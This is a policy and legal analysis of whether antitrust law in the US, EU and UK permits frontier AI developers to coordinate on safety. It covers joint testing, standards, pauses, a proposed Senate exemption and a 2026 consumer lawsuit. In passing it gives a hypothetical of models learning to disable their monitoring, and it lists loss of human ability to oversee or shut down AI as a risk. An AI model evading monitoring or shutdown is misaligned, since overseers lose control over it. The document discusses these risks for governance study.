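Developers who think rivalry is making them careless could agree to be more careful. In part of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms would rather pace, and each races only because it expects the other to. A binding agreement is the obvious solution, but competition law judges such an agreement mostly by which freedoms the companies give up, and much less by their reasons for giving them up.

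### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, although an informal understanding can be enough. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI sees this and delays one too, neither has broken section 1. They might have broken it if each had first told the other that it would wait.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, meaning that a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that agreements to limit output ordinarily fall into this group, along with price fixing and market division, because they are so likely to harm competition.

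Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also has some benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the choice of test often decides the result.

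A restriction that would be illegal on its own may escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning part of a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. Lawyers call a restriction "naked" if it has no such project behind it. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* argues on this basis that competitors developing a product together may sometimes need to agree even on the price they pay for an input.

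If two developers set up a joint laboratory to test whether models could help make biological weapons, a promise not to use each other's confidential results in their own products would probably be ancillary, because neither would share its results otherwise. It would be much harder to defend an agreement not to release any new model for a year, because the laboratory could do its work without that agreement.

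### Professional Engineers and the safety defence

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work.

The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so judges could not consider whether it harmed engineering. The Court also held that engineers' frequent work on large projects that affect public safety did not justify an exception.

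Lawyers disagree about how much the decision rules out. On a broad reading, a court may consider only effects on competition, so it cannot weigh lives saved against harm to competition. One unnamed antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably forbids such balancing. The expert added that accepting one benefit unrelated to competition would invite claims for many others.

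On a narrower reading, the decision bars only the claim that competition is itself too dangerous. The Court accepted that ethical rules may promote competition, and a safety agreement might do the same. If developers agree on a way to measure how often their models leak private data, buyers can compare the models and developers have a reason to improve them. In a 1993 case about universities that had agreed on financial aid, a federal appeals court ordered a full inquiry into whether the agreement had widened students' choice. Social benefits could count, but only if the universities described them as benefits to competition.

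Nicholas Felstead, the lawyer who wrote *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, sees some merit in treating frontier AI as different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is one of scale. The Court has since shown little interest in widening the exception, and in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) it again refused to relax the Sherman Act for organisations that claimed to serve important social goals.

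The narrower reading is probably better, and it protects most joint safety work. It gives little protection to a pause, because a pause improves safety by suppressing competition.

### Article 101 and British law

European law gives companies a more formal chance to defend a restriction. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including those that limit "technical development, or investment". The Commission does not have to prove a formal agreement. According to Mayer Brown, a senior official has confirmed, in the context of pricing algorithms, that a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough.

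Under Article 101(3), an agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if the companies prove four things:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

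A pause might meet the first condition if a court accepts a safer product as technical progress. The second would be easier to meet if the pause were meant to prevent a disaster that threatened everyone rather than an attack on a hospital, because the Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society only where the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers the agreement harms. The companies would struggle to meet the third if each could take the same precautions alone. The fourth may be the hardest, since a pause that included every leading developer would stop competition to build better models, though competition to sell existing ones would continue.

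European law also has an exception with no clear American counterpart. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule served the proper practice of law. In 2023 the same court held that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A cap on training would probably be such an agreement, so its defenders would have to rely on Article 101(3).

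The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has a similar ban and the same four conditions. The CMA has issued unusually generous guidance on agreements to fight climate change, under which it counts benefits to all UK consumers and not only to the product's buyers. That guidance does not cover AI. Ministers can also exclude an agreement from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic.

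### Sharing vulnerabilities, testing models and writing standards

Sharing information about vulnerabilities restrains competition very little. If one developer tells another that a certain kind of prompt defeats its safeguards, both can still build and sell what they like. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share such information, although it has published few details.

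Rivals that share safety warnings run a risk under competition law if they also pass on commercial information. A warning that a model can write working malware is technical information. But if the developer adds that it will need until March to fix the problem, its competitors learn that they can wait until March too without losing ground. The companies could reduce this risk by sending reports through a neutral body that removes launch dates, prices and customers' names.

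Testing each other's models also leaves each company free to decide what to release, but it gives the tester a closer look at a competitor's product. The rule of reason would probably apply here too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have done so because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract scrutiny. Anyone could buy the released models, so neither company needed antitrust permission to study them.

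Tests of a rival's unreleased models would be more useful for safety than tests of released ones, but they would also be legally riskier because the tester could work out what its competitor was about to sell. A separate team that reports only on dangers, or an outside evaluator, would reduce that risk. The arrangement would be much harder to defend if the results reached the people who set prices or launch dates, or if either company could ask the other to hold a model back.

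Writing a common standard goes further because it affects how companies design their products. Courts generally apply the rule of reason, since standards can help buyers compare products. But a standard can also keep a competitor out of the market. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its model code. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and the proposal failed. A jury later found one of the steel companies liable under the Sherman Act, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat its conduct as protected lobbying.

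The steel makers' conduct is one reason to be cautious about standards that the largest developers write for themselves. An AI standard would be safest in law if outsiders could help write it, any competent developer could pass its tests, and companies remained free to do more than it required. If the leading developers promised to boycott anyone who failed it, even a reasonable standard could become an illegal agreement.

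### Release thresholds, training caps and pauses

When companies agree on a threshold for release, they restrict when each may sell its products. Law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint at which a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must pass agreed alignment tests before development or release continues. If the companies present this as a safety standard, a court might apply the rule of reason. If the court concludes that they have agreed to withhold products, it could apply the per se rule.

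The agreement would look more like a standard if the threshold were public, an outside body designed the test, and each company decided for itself whether its model had passed. Letting competitors vote on one another's releases would make it look more like a cartel. If only the leading company's next model were close to the threshold, the other four would have a commercial reason to set the threshold slightly lower so that it covered that model, and a court would take that motive into account.

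A cap on training runs restrains research itself. Five developers might agree that none will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations for a year. That would forbid a safe model above the limit and allow a dangerous one below it, so the cap is harder to defend as narrowly tailored than a threshold based on dangerous abilities. But regulators could check compliance with a cap more easily, and the companies could argue that they were limiting only one input and would still compete to use it efficiently. A court with little experience of such agreements might then hesitate to apply the per se rule, but the legal risk would be high.

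Pausing together restrains development, release or both, and carries the most legal risk of the six. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the best-developed version in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. When one model failed, its developer would pause and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until the first had investigated and met agreed safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* analyses four ways to organise this:

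| Design | How it works | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| **Mutual auditor** | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports any developer's failure | Uncertain, with a reasonable argument for the rule of reason |
| **Pausing agreement** | Developers promise one another to pause | Considerable risk of per se illegality |
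| **Legal requirement** | A statute or regulation orders the pause | No violation in complying |

Even with separate contracts with an auditor, one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and a court could treat the contracts together as one agreement between competitors. The auditor's independence and objective tests would help, because the companies could not choose when to stop work.

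Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. The companies need to promise to stop, notify one another, check that the others have stopped and punish anyone who hasn't, and each of these is evidence of an agreement. Vagueness makes a promise safer from a plaintiff but also useless to a competitor deciding whether to trust it.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI, and to start assisting it, could run into the same problem. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but assisting another company requires that company's consent, which might turn a unilateral decision into an unlawful agreement to restrict output. Much would depend on the terms, which OpenAI's Charter leaves to be settled later.

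### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later widened, protects joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount. The Act covers joint testing and exchanges of research information, but its main protection depends on a contract to carry out a joint venture, so an informal exchange between two safety teams might not qualify.

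The Act also excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, and agreements that limit members' other research, unless those limits protect the venture's confidential information. An excluded agreement is still subject to the ordinary Sherman Act, but it is not necessarily illegal. Felstead would amend the Act to allow safety pauses with specific triggers, time limits and outside review.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats their statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, output or release dates. In 2015 Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted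 exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Congress originally set the Act to expire in 2025 and later extended it for short periods, so companies cannot assume its protection will continue.

Neither cybersecurity measure was written with a model's knowledge of biology in mind. The two laws and the 2014 statement therefore cover the six kinds of conduct unevenly:

| Conduct | Joint research law | Cybersecurity law and statement |
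|---|---|---|
| **Sharing vulnerabilities** | Yes, if part of a contract for joint research | Yes for cyber threats, doubtful for other dangers |
| **Testing each other's models** | Probably, but not exchanges of launch plans | Only for cyber threats that the tests reveal |
| **Writing a common standard** | Protects a qualifying standards body, but not the companies taking part | No |
| **Agreeing a release threshold** | Probably not | No |
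| **Capping training runs** | No | No |
| **Pausing together** | No | No |

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they begin. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue or that it will, or it may decline to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, so it could still sue later. By November 2025, apparently no frontier developer had asked for a letter, possibly because a refusal to answer would leave the company more exposed than before.

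Several contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey nonetheless preferred such letters to a new exemption. One wanted prompt answers, which is reasonable when developers can release several models in a year. In 2020 the two agencies promised answers within seven days on joint projects to fight Covid-19, so they can act quickly when they consider a matter urgent.

The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, included a safety zone for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. With five leading American developers, a project between two might have qualified, but one among all five could not. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

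A judge may find the agencies' view persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue quickly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported a suit by four consumers eight days after Amodei published his pacing proposal.

A binding legal order protects companies much better than official encouragement does, because companies that obey an order are not conspiring. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew of and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. AI developers would therefore be exposed to antitrust liability if they agreed a schedule among themselves in response to a president's request to slow down.

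Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Government lawyers would also have to explain why slowing AI development counts as national defence. That would be easier for a pause to fix dangerous cyber capabilities than for a general slowdown.

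### Two agreements between carmakers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been sharing patents on pollution controls since 1955, which looked like cooperation to reduce smog. The department alleged that they had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date and had repeatedly tried to delay that date.

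According to the department, the companies agreed in 1964 to keep exhaust controls off new cars in California until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them earlier. Independent manufacturers outside the alleged agreement then showed the regulator what was possible. California approved their devices, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models. The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls.

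In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a more technical agreement. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it revealed the cartel. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets a car use more of it between refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes, refill ranges and expected consumption. Their cars could meet the legal minimum for exhaust cleaning, but each company knew the others would not try to exceed it.

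The Commission told the carmakers that some of their cooperation raised no competition concerns, namely a common filler neck, shared quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software. AI developers could similarly agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge, or that everyone will test for at least 40 days. But an agreement that nobody will test for longer than 40 days would remove the incentive to do better.

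A pause differs from both cases because its purpose is to increase precaution, and a developer that stops training gives up future sales. But it also stops paying for training runs that can cost billions, and it no longer has to fear that a competitor will overtake it. A company losing money in a price war might welcome that. A judge would therefore have reason to ask for evidence of the danger before accepting that the companies were making a sacrifice.

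### Preventing a catastrophe to preserve output

The best antitrust argument for an agreement to pause is that, by preventing a disaster, it might increase the total amount that companies produce over time, even if it delays the next model. A disaster that destroyed the industry, or everyone who buys from it, would also end its output. Judges could consider this argument without weighing lives against competition.

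Suppose a six-month pause leaves existing models on sale but costs customers $20 billion in delayed improvements. If all future AI products are worth $2 trillion to customers, and a disaster would end the market, the pause benefits customers if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. This argument counts only what customers would lose in the AI market, so it fits the Sherman Act better than an appeal to public safety.

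*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) gives some support for letting rivals agree on safety. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on rules. Developers could argue that frontier AI will not remain available unless they agree on limits. The comparison is imperfect, since companies already sell AI models without such an agreement. The NCAA also lost under the rule of reason.

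The engineers could have made a similar argument, that deadly accidents would drive clients away and shrink the market for engineering. To avoid losing as the engineers did, developers would have to show that one company's accident could end the market for all of them, and that no company could prevent it by being careful alone. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how this could be true, but the firms in it compare their own profits, which a cartel would also raise. A court would want to know how the agreement affected customers.

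The larger problem is evidence, because no one can reliably measure whether a pause lowers the risk by 1 percentage point or by 0.01. On the figures above, the smaller reduction would be worth only $200 million. The defence is more plausible for a short pause, when the companies can point to a specific fault found in testing and a planned repair, than for an open-ended slowdown. A company that relied on this defence would also have to prove in court that the industry's products, including its own, might cause a catastrophe.

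## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for slowing development

Most companies would want to know that an agreement to slow down is lawful before making it, rather than have a court decide later whether preventing a catastrophe counts as preserving output. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government for that kind of assurance, which led to an argument about whether AI companies needed it. People on both sides often used "exemption", "waiver" and "safe harbour" interchangeably, but each protects a company in a different way.

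### Four kinds of protection

A statutory exemption removes specified conduct from antitrust law, and only Congress can create one. A customer can still sue, but will lose if the exemption covers what the companies did.

An exemption is harder to use if Congress includes an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant win by proving certain facts. Suppose three developers delay their models because of a security flaw, and a customer sues. If the law plainly exempts such delays, a judge might dismiss the case at once. If the developers must first prove that safety was their only motive, the customer's lawyers will probably get to read their emails about the delay.

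A safe harbour protects any company that meets a list of conditions. Congress can write one that binds the courts, but the Justice Department and the FTC can only promise not to sue companies that meet theirs.

Guidance explains how the agencies read the law, and a review letter applies that reading to one company's plan. Mondaq points out that neither can create an exemption that Congress has not passed.

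| Protection | Who can grant it | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| **Statutory exemption** | Congress | Defeats them if it covers the conduct |
| **Affirmative defence** | Usually Congress | Defeats them if the company proves the required facts |
| **Safe harbour** | Congress, or the agencies for their own cases | Only one written by Congress defeats them |
| **Guidance or review letter** | The Justice Department or the FTC | Does not stop them, but may persuade a judge |

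### From the withdrawn guidelines to Amodei's waiver

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what should replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had withdrawn in December 2024. RAND and several other groups urged them to address AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The old guidelines did not cover AI, but the article argues that their withdrawal made companies' lawyers more cautious. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The agencies do not appear to have issued any by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for it.

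People were already discussing a joint pause by then. In June, Felstead was responding to an Anthropic essay that had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause because AI systems might one day design their own successors.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and international agreements. The second step raised the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that the government could mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. It would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported.

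It is unclear which of the four protections a "waiver" would be. If the Justice Department issued one on its own authority, it would probably be a promise not to sue, and customers could still sue. The request also concerned conversations, which Miller took to include discussion of joint limits on the pace of development. Permission to discuss such limits would not cover adopting them.

In a passage of the same essay quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei ranked regulation above private agreements, calling regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing" because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. On 30 November he published a second part with five principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, according to his post in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Companies would not need an antitrust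 waiver to obey such a legal limit.

OpenAI saw less of a legal obstacle. On 14 September Sam Altman said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work on public confidence in frontier AI. The next day its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The Indian Express reported that he thought the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

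Lehane and Amodei could both be right. Existing law probably allows companies to compare safety tests, but probably not to agree on when each will train its next model. Lehane's reported remarks cover comparing safety tests but do not settle whether companies may coordinate training schedules.

### Objections to an exemption

Speaking for himself at Georgetown University on 15 September, FTC chair Ferguson said that companies wanting both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". His worry makes sense, because regulation could keep newcomers out while the exemption let the existing companies stop competing with one another. But his argument is about motives and does not show that developers can slow down safely without an agreement.

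Stanley Woodward, by then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He said anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern "would get a meeting", and he alluded to the department's 2014 statement on sharing cyber threats. A meeting could lead to a useful review letter.

Two officials from the Biden administration thought existing law was enough. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that the law already covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". On that view, the government can act against a careless developer without asking its competitors to restrain it. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, said that AI companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products, and that "legitimate collaboration" on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

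Kanter's second point is probably true of shared warnings and joint tests, but it does not settle whether a joint slowdown is legitimate, which the companies would want to know. His first point depends on whether it is viable for a developer to be careful alone, and it is not in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Cohere, which competes with the larger developers, objected to who would make the decisions. Its co-founder Aidan Gomez wrote that the rules could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A slowdown at the frontier might help Cohere by giving it time to catch up, so his objection is strongest if the leading companies also set standards that everyone else must meet.

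In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They favour a temporary structure for safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership. This would let companies hold any talks they need now without an exemption that might outlast the emergency.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another thought a standard-setting body might be enough. A third accepted that explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance, and feared a slippery slope without either.

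The experts gave different reasons for opposing an exemption. One preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it, whereas new technology might make a law outdated. Another doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption to fit every case, and a third pointed to industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The flexibility of guidance is an advantage, but it also makes guidance less dependable for a company. The Chamber did not name the experts or report how many held each view, so the panel is better evidence of the arguments than of how widely the profession shares them.

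The case for legislation rests on companies' caution about antitrust law. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason they don't cooperate more. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation by foreign developers only cautiously, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

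Distillation also gives the companies a reason to delay together. If two American developers have similar models and only one holds back its release, a Chinese developer can copy the other's model. The company that waited then loses sales without preventing the copying. An agreement to limit both releases could prevent it, but a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on output.

The Just Security article is not neutral, because it comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject and supports the bill. Lehane's account also suggests that lawyers have not stopped all safety work between rivals. But the three companies in his account can afford good lawyers, and smaller developers may find the legal uncertainty harder to manage.

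### The Senate bill

Congress had draft exemptions before Amodei asked for a waiver. The broader one is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced on 23 July 2026. It lists six kinds of danger:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
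- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- self-improvement by AI that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

One part of the bill protects companies that share information or assistance in good faith to deal with these dangers. The other protects agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. Before starting such a delay, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which danger concerns them and what they plan to restrict, but they do not need its approval.

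The bill would therefore protect some joint slowdowns. The list would cover an agreement to postpone training for three months because models had learned to disable their monitoring, but not a slowdown meant to give workers time to find new jobs. An open-ended slowdown would be hard to tie to a specific danger.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that, more likely than not, it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. Other purposes could account for only an insubstantial part of its conduct. For example, a developer that saved $3 billion on training by joining a six-month delay might still qualify if it described the saving in its documents as a welcome side effect, but it probably would not if its finance department had proposed the delay.

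The sharing part of the bill does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, but that list does not expressly limit the part on delays. If five developers agreed to take turns training frontier models, one each quarter, so that outside testers could keep up, the agreement would look like dividing a market. The case would depend on whether they could prove that safety was their only purpose.

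The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. A pause that let a reckless competitor take the lead might meet the second condition. Harm to customers alone would not be enough. This would be a large change from *Professional Engineers*, which a plaintiff would otherwise probably cite against the companies.

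Just Security considers it highly unlikely that companies could abuse the exemption. The burden of proof should deter many of them, but the bill sets no time limit and requires no outside review. It also keeps the companies' notices secret, so customers might not learn of a delay unless someone announced it.

### The Latta amendment

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted the weaker text, an amendment, in June, five weeks before he co-sponsored Schiff and Banks' bill in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers much the same dangers as the bill and also puts the burden of proof on the companies. But it protects exchanges of information or assistance for "coordinating strategies" that involve delay, rather than the agreements to delay that the bill protects.

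A plaintiff could therefore argue that companies may discuss a pause but not agree to one. The companies could answer that requiring them to notify the government of any "proposed coordinated delay" would make little sense if the delay remained illegal. A court could accept either argument.

| | Senate bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **Security cooperation** | Protected | Protected |
| **Agreement to slow down** | Expressly protected | Uncertain |
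| **Notice before a delay** | Justice Department | Attorney general and FTC |
| **Burden of proof** | Companies | Companies |
| **Grounds for the government to intervene** | Companies fail to prove their purpose, or listed risks are likely to rise | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts |

The last row matters most for a long pause because, under the amendment, the companies would lose their immunity if either agency determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An FTC chair as suspicious as Ferguson might reach that conclusion quickly. The amendment would give companies reasonable protection for security cooperation, but they could not safely rely on it for a slowdown.

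Neither text would remove every legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown also raises questions about trade secrets, directors' duties to shareholders and state laws on frontier AI.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini since 12 September.

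The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, so subscribers get less for their money. Suppose an agreement delayed by three months an improvement worth $2 a month to each subscriber. Each would lose $6, which is too little to justify suing alone. Together, 20 million subscribers would lose $120 million, and the triple damages they seek would come to $360 million.

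The plaintiffs also want an injunction against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates. Each company could still slow down on its own, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that AI development should slow down, but call the alleged agreement a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

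The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to Stan, the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work as confirmation. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows intent.

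The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when people at several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. An agreement would relieve that pressure, so the statement is evidence that the companies had a motive to coordinate. It also undermines the plaintiffs' suggestion that each company should slow down by itself.

### Parallel announcements and an agreement

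The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that the companies made an agreement rather than merely expressing similar opinions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough for such a complaint. The plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, though they do not need a signed contract.

The public replies to Amodei were vague, and none set a limit on training or a date for a pause. Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. That firm promise matched the first of Amodei's three steps, but a company can admit evaluators without delaying any model. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

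The waiver request is also ambiguous evidence, because a company that asks permission before certain conversations may be planning an illegal agreement or avoiding one. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait is more useful to the plaintiffs, but he was talking about work on public confidence, which could mean evaluators and testing.

Later delays do not show whether the companies had an agreement. OpenAI paused in September after a security incident, which gave it a reason of its own to pause. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such delays would be stronger evidence of an agreement if each company had known in advance how long the other would wait, or had checked that the other was keeping its word.

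Lehane's weeks of joint work are probably the plaintiffs' most promising lead. Meetings about test methods would help the defendants, but any discussion of launch dates or the size of the next training run would give the plaintiffs something much closer to an agreement. The plaintiffs may never see the records, because a judge could dismiss the case before the companies have to hand them over.

Proving damages would be another problem for the plaintiffs, who sued only six days after the alleged acceptance and so had little time to lose anything. They would have to estimate how good the models would have been without an agreement, and separate the agreement's effect from delays that each company chose on its own.

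SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October, according to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. This is the latest reported ruling, and it does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

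Guidance from the agencies would not have prevented the suit. Even if Congress had passed the Senate bill in time, it might not have protected the companies, because it would have required them to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. Claiming the exemption would also have been awkward for them, since they deny having an agreement.

Four of the companies now face opposite demands. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. They want a judge to halt new models until safety measures catch up, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. If the non-profits won, the companies could slow down together without an antitrust exemption, because each would be obeying a court order. A pause the companies negotiated among themselves to settle the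 case would be less clearly safe from antitrust liability.

Congress could also order a slowdown. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have stressed the need to regulate AI. Unless the Senate bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the new majority may prefer mandatory rules to an exemption for voluntary agreements.

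## Safety rules as a barrier to new developers

A law that ordered every frontier developer to slow down would need no antitrust exemption, but it could still protect established companies from newcomers. Milder rules on testing, reporting and security can do this too. This can happen without any agreement among the established companies, as long as the rules burden newcomers more.

### Fixed costs, delay and official discretion

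Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. A developer needs one set of safety procedures and one team to run the required tests, whether it has a million customers or a billion. If these cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.02 per cent of that revenue on them, a company with $500 million spends 2 per cent, and a start-up with $20 million spends half.

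Published estimates for large models are scarce. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. For a $100 million model, that is $70,000 to $1.34 million, far below the $10 million in the example. The 19-fold range could be explained by a cost that stays roughly the same as investment grows, in which case smaller developers would spend a larger share of their investment on compliance. The Future Society based its figures on the European Parliament's draft, not the final Act. It also wanted stricter rules for these models, so it had a reason to welcome a low number.

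Some estimates of compliance costs cannot show whether they fall more heavily on smaller companies. According to Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy paper, an earlier impact assessment calculated these costs as a fixed proportion of the value of the whole AI market, which assumes that they are spread evenly. Intellera instead modelled a single company with €23.2 million in revenue, 150 employees and about €3.4 million a year for AI research. A fixed cost of €340,000 would take a tenth of that company's research budget.

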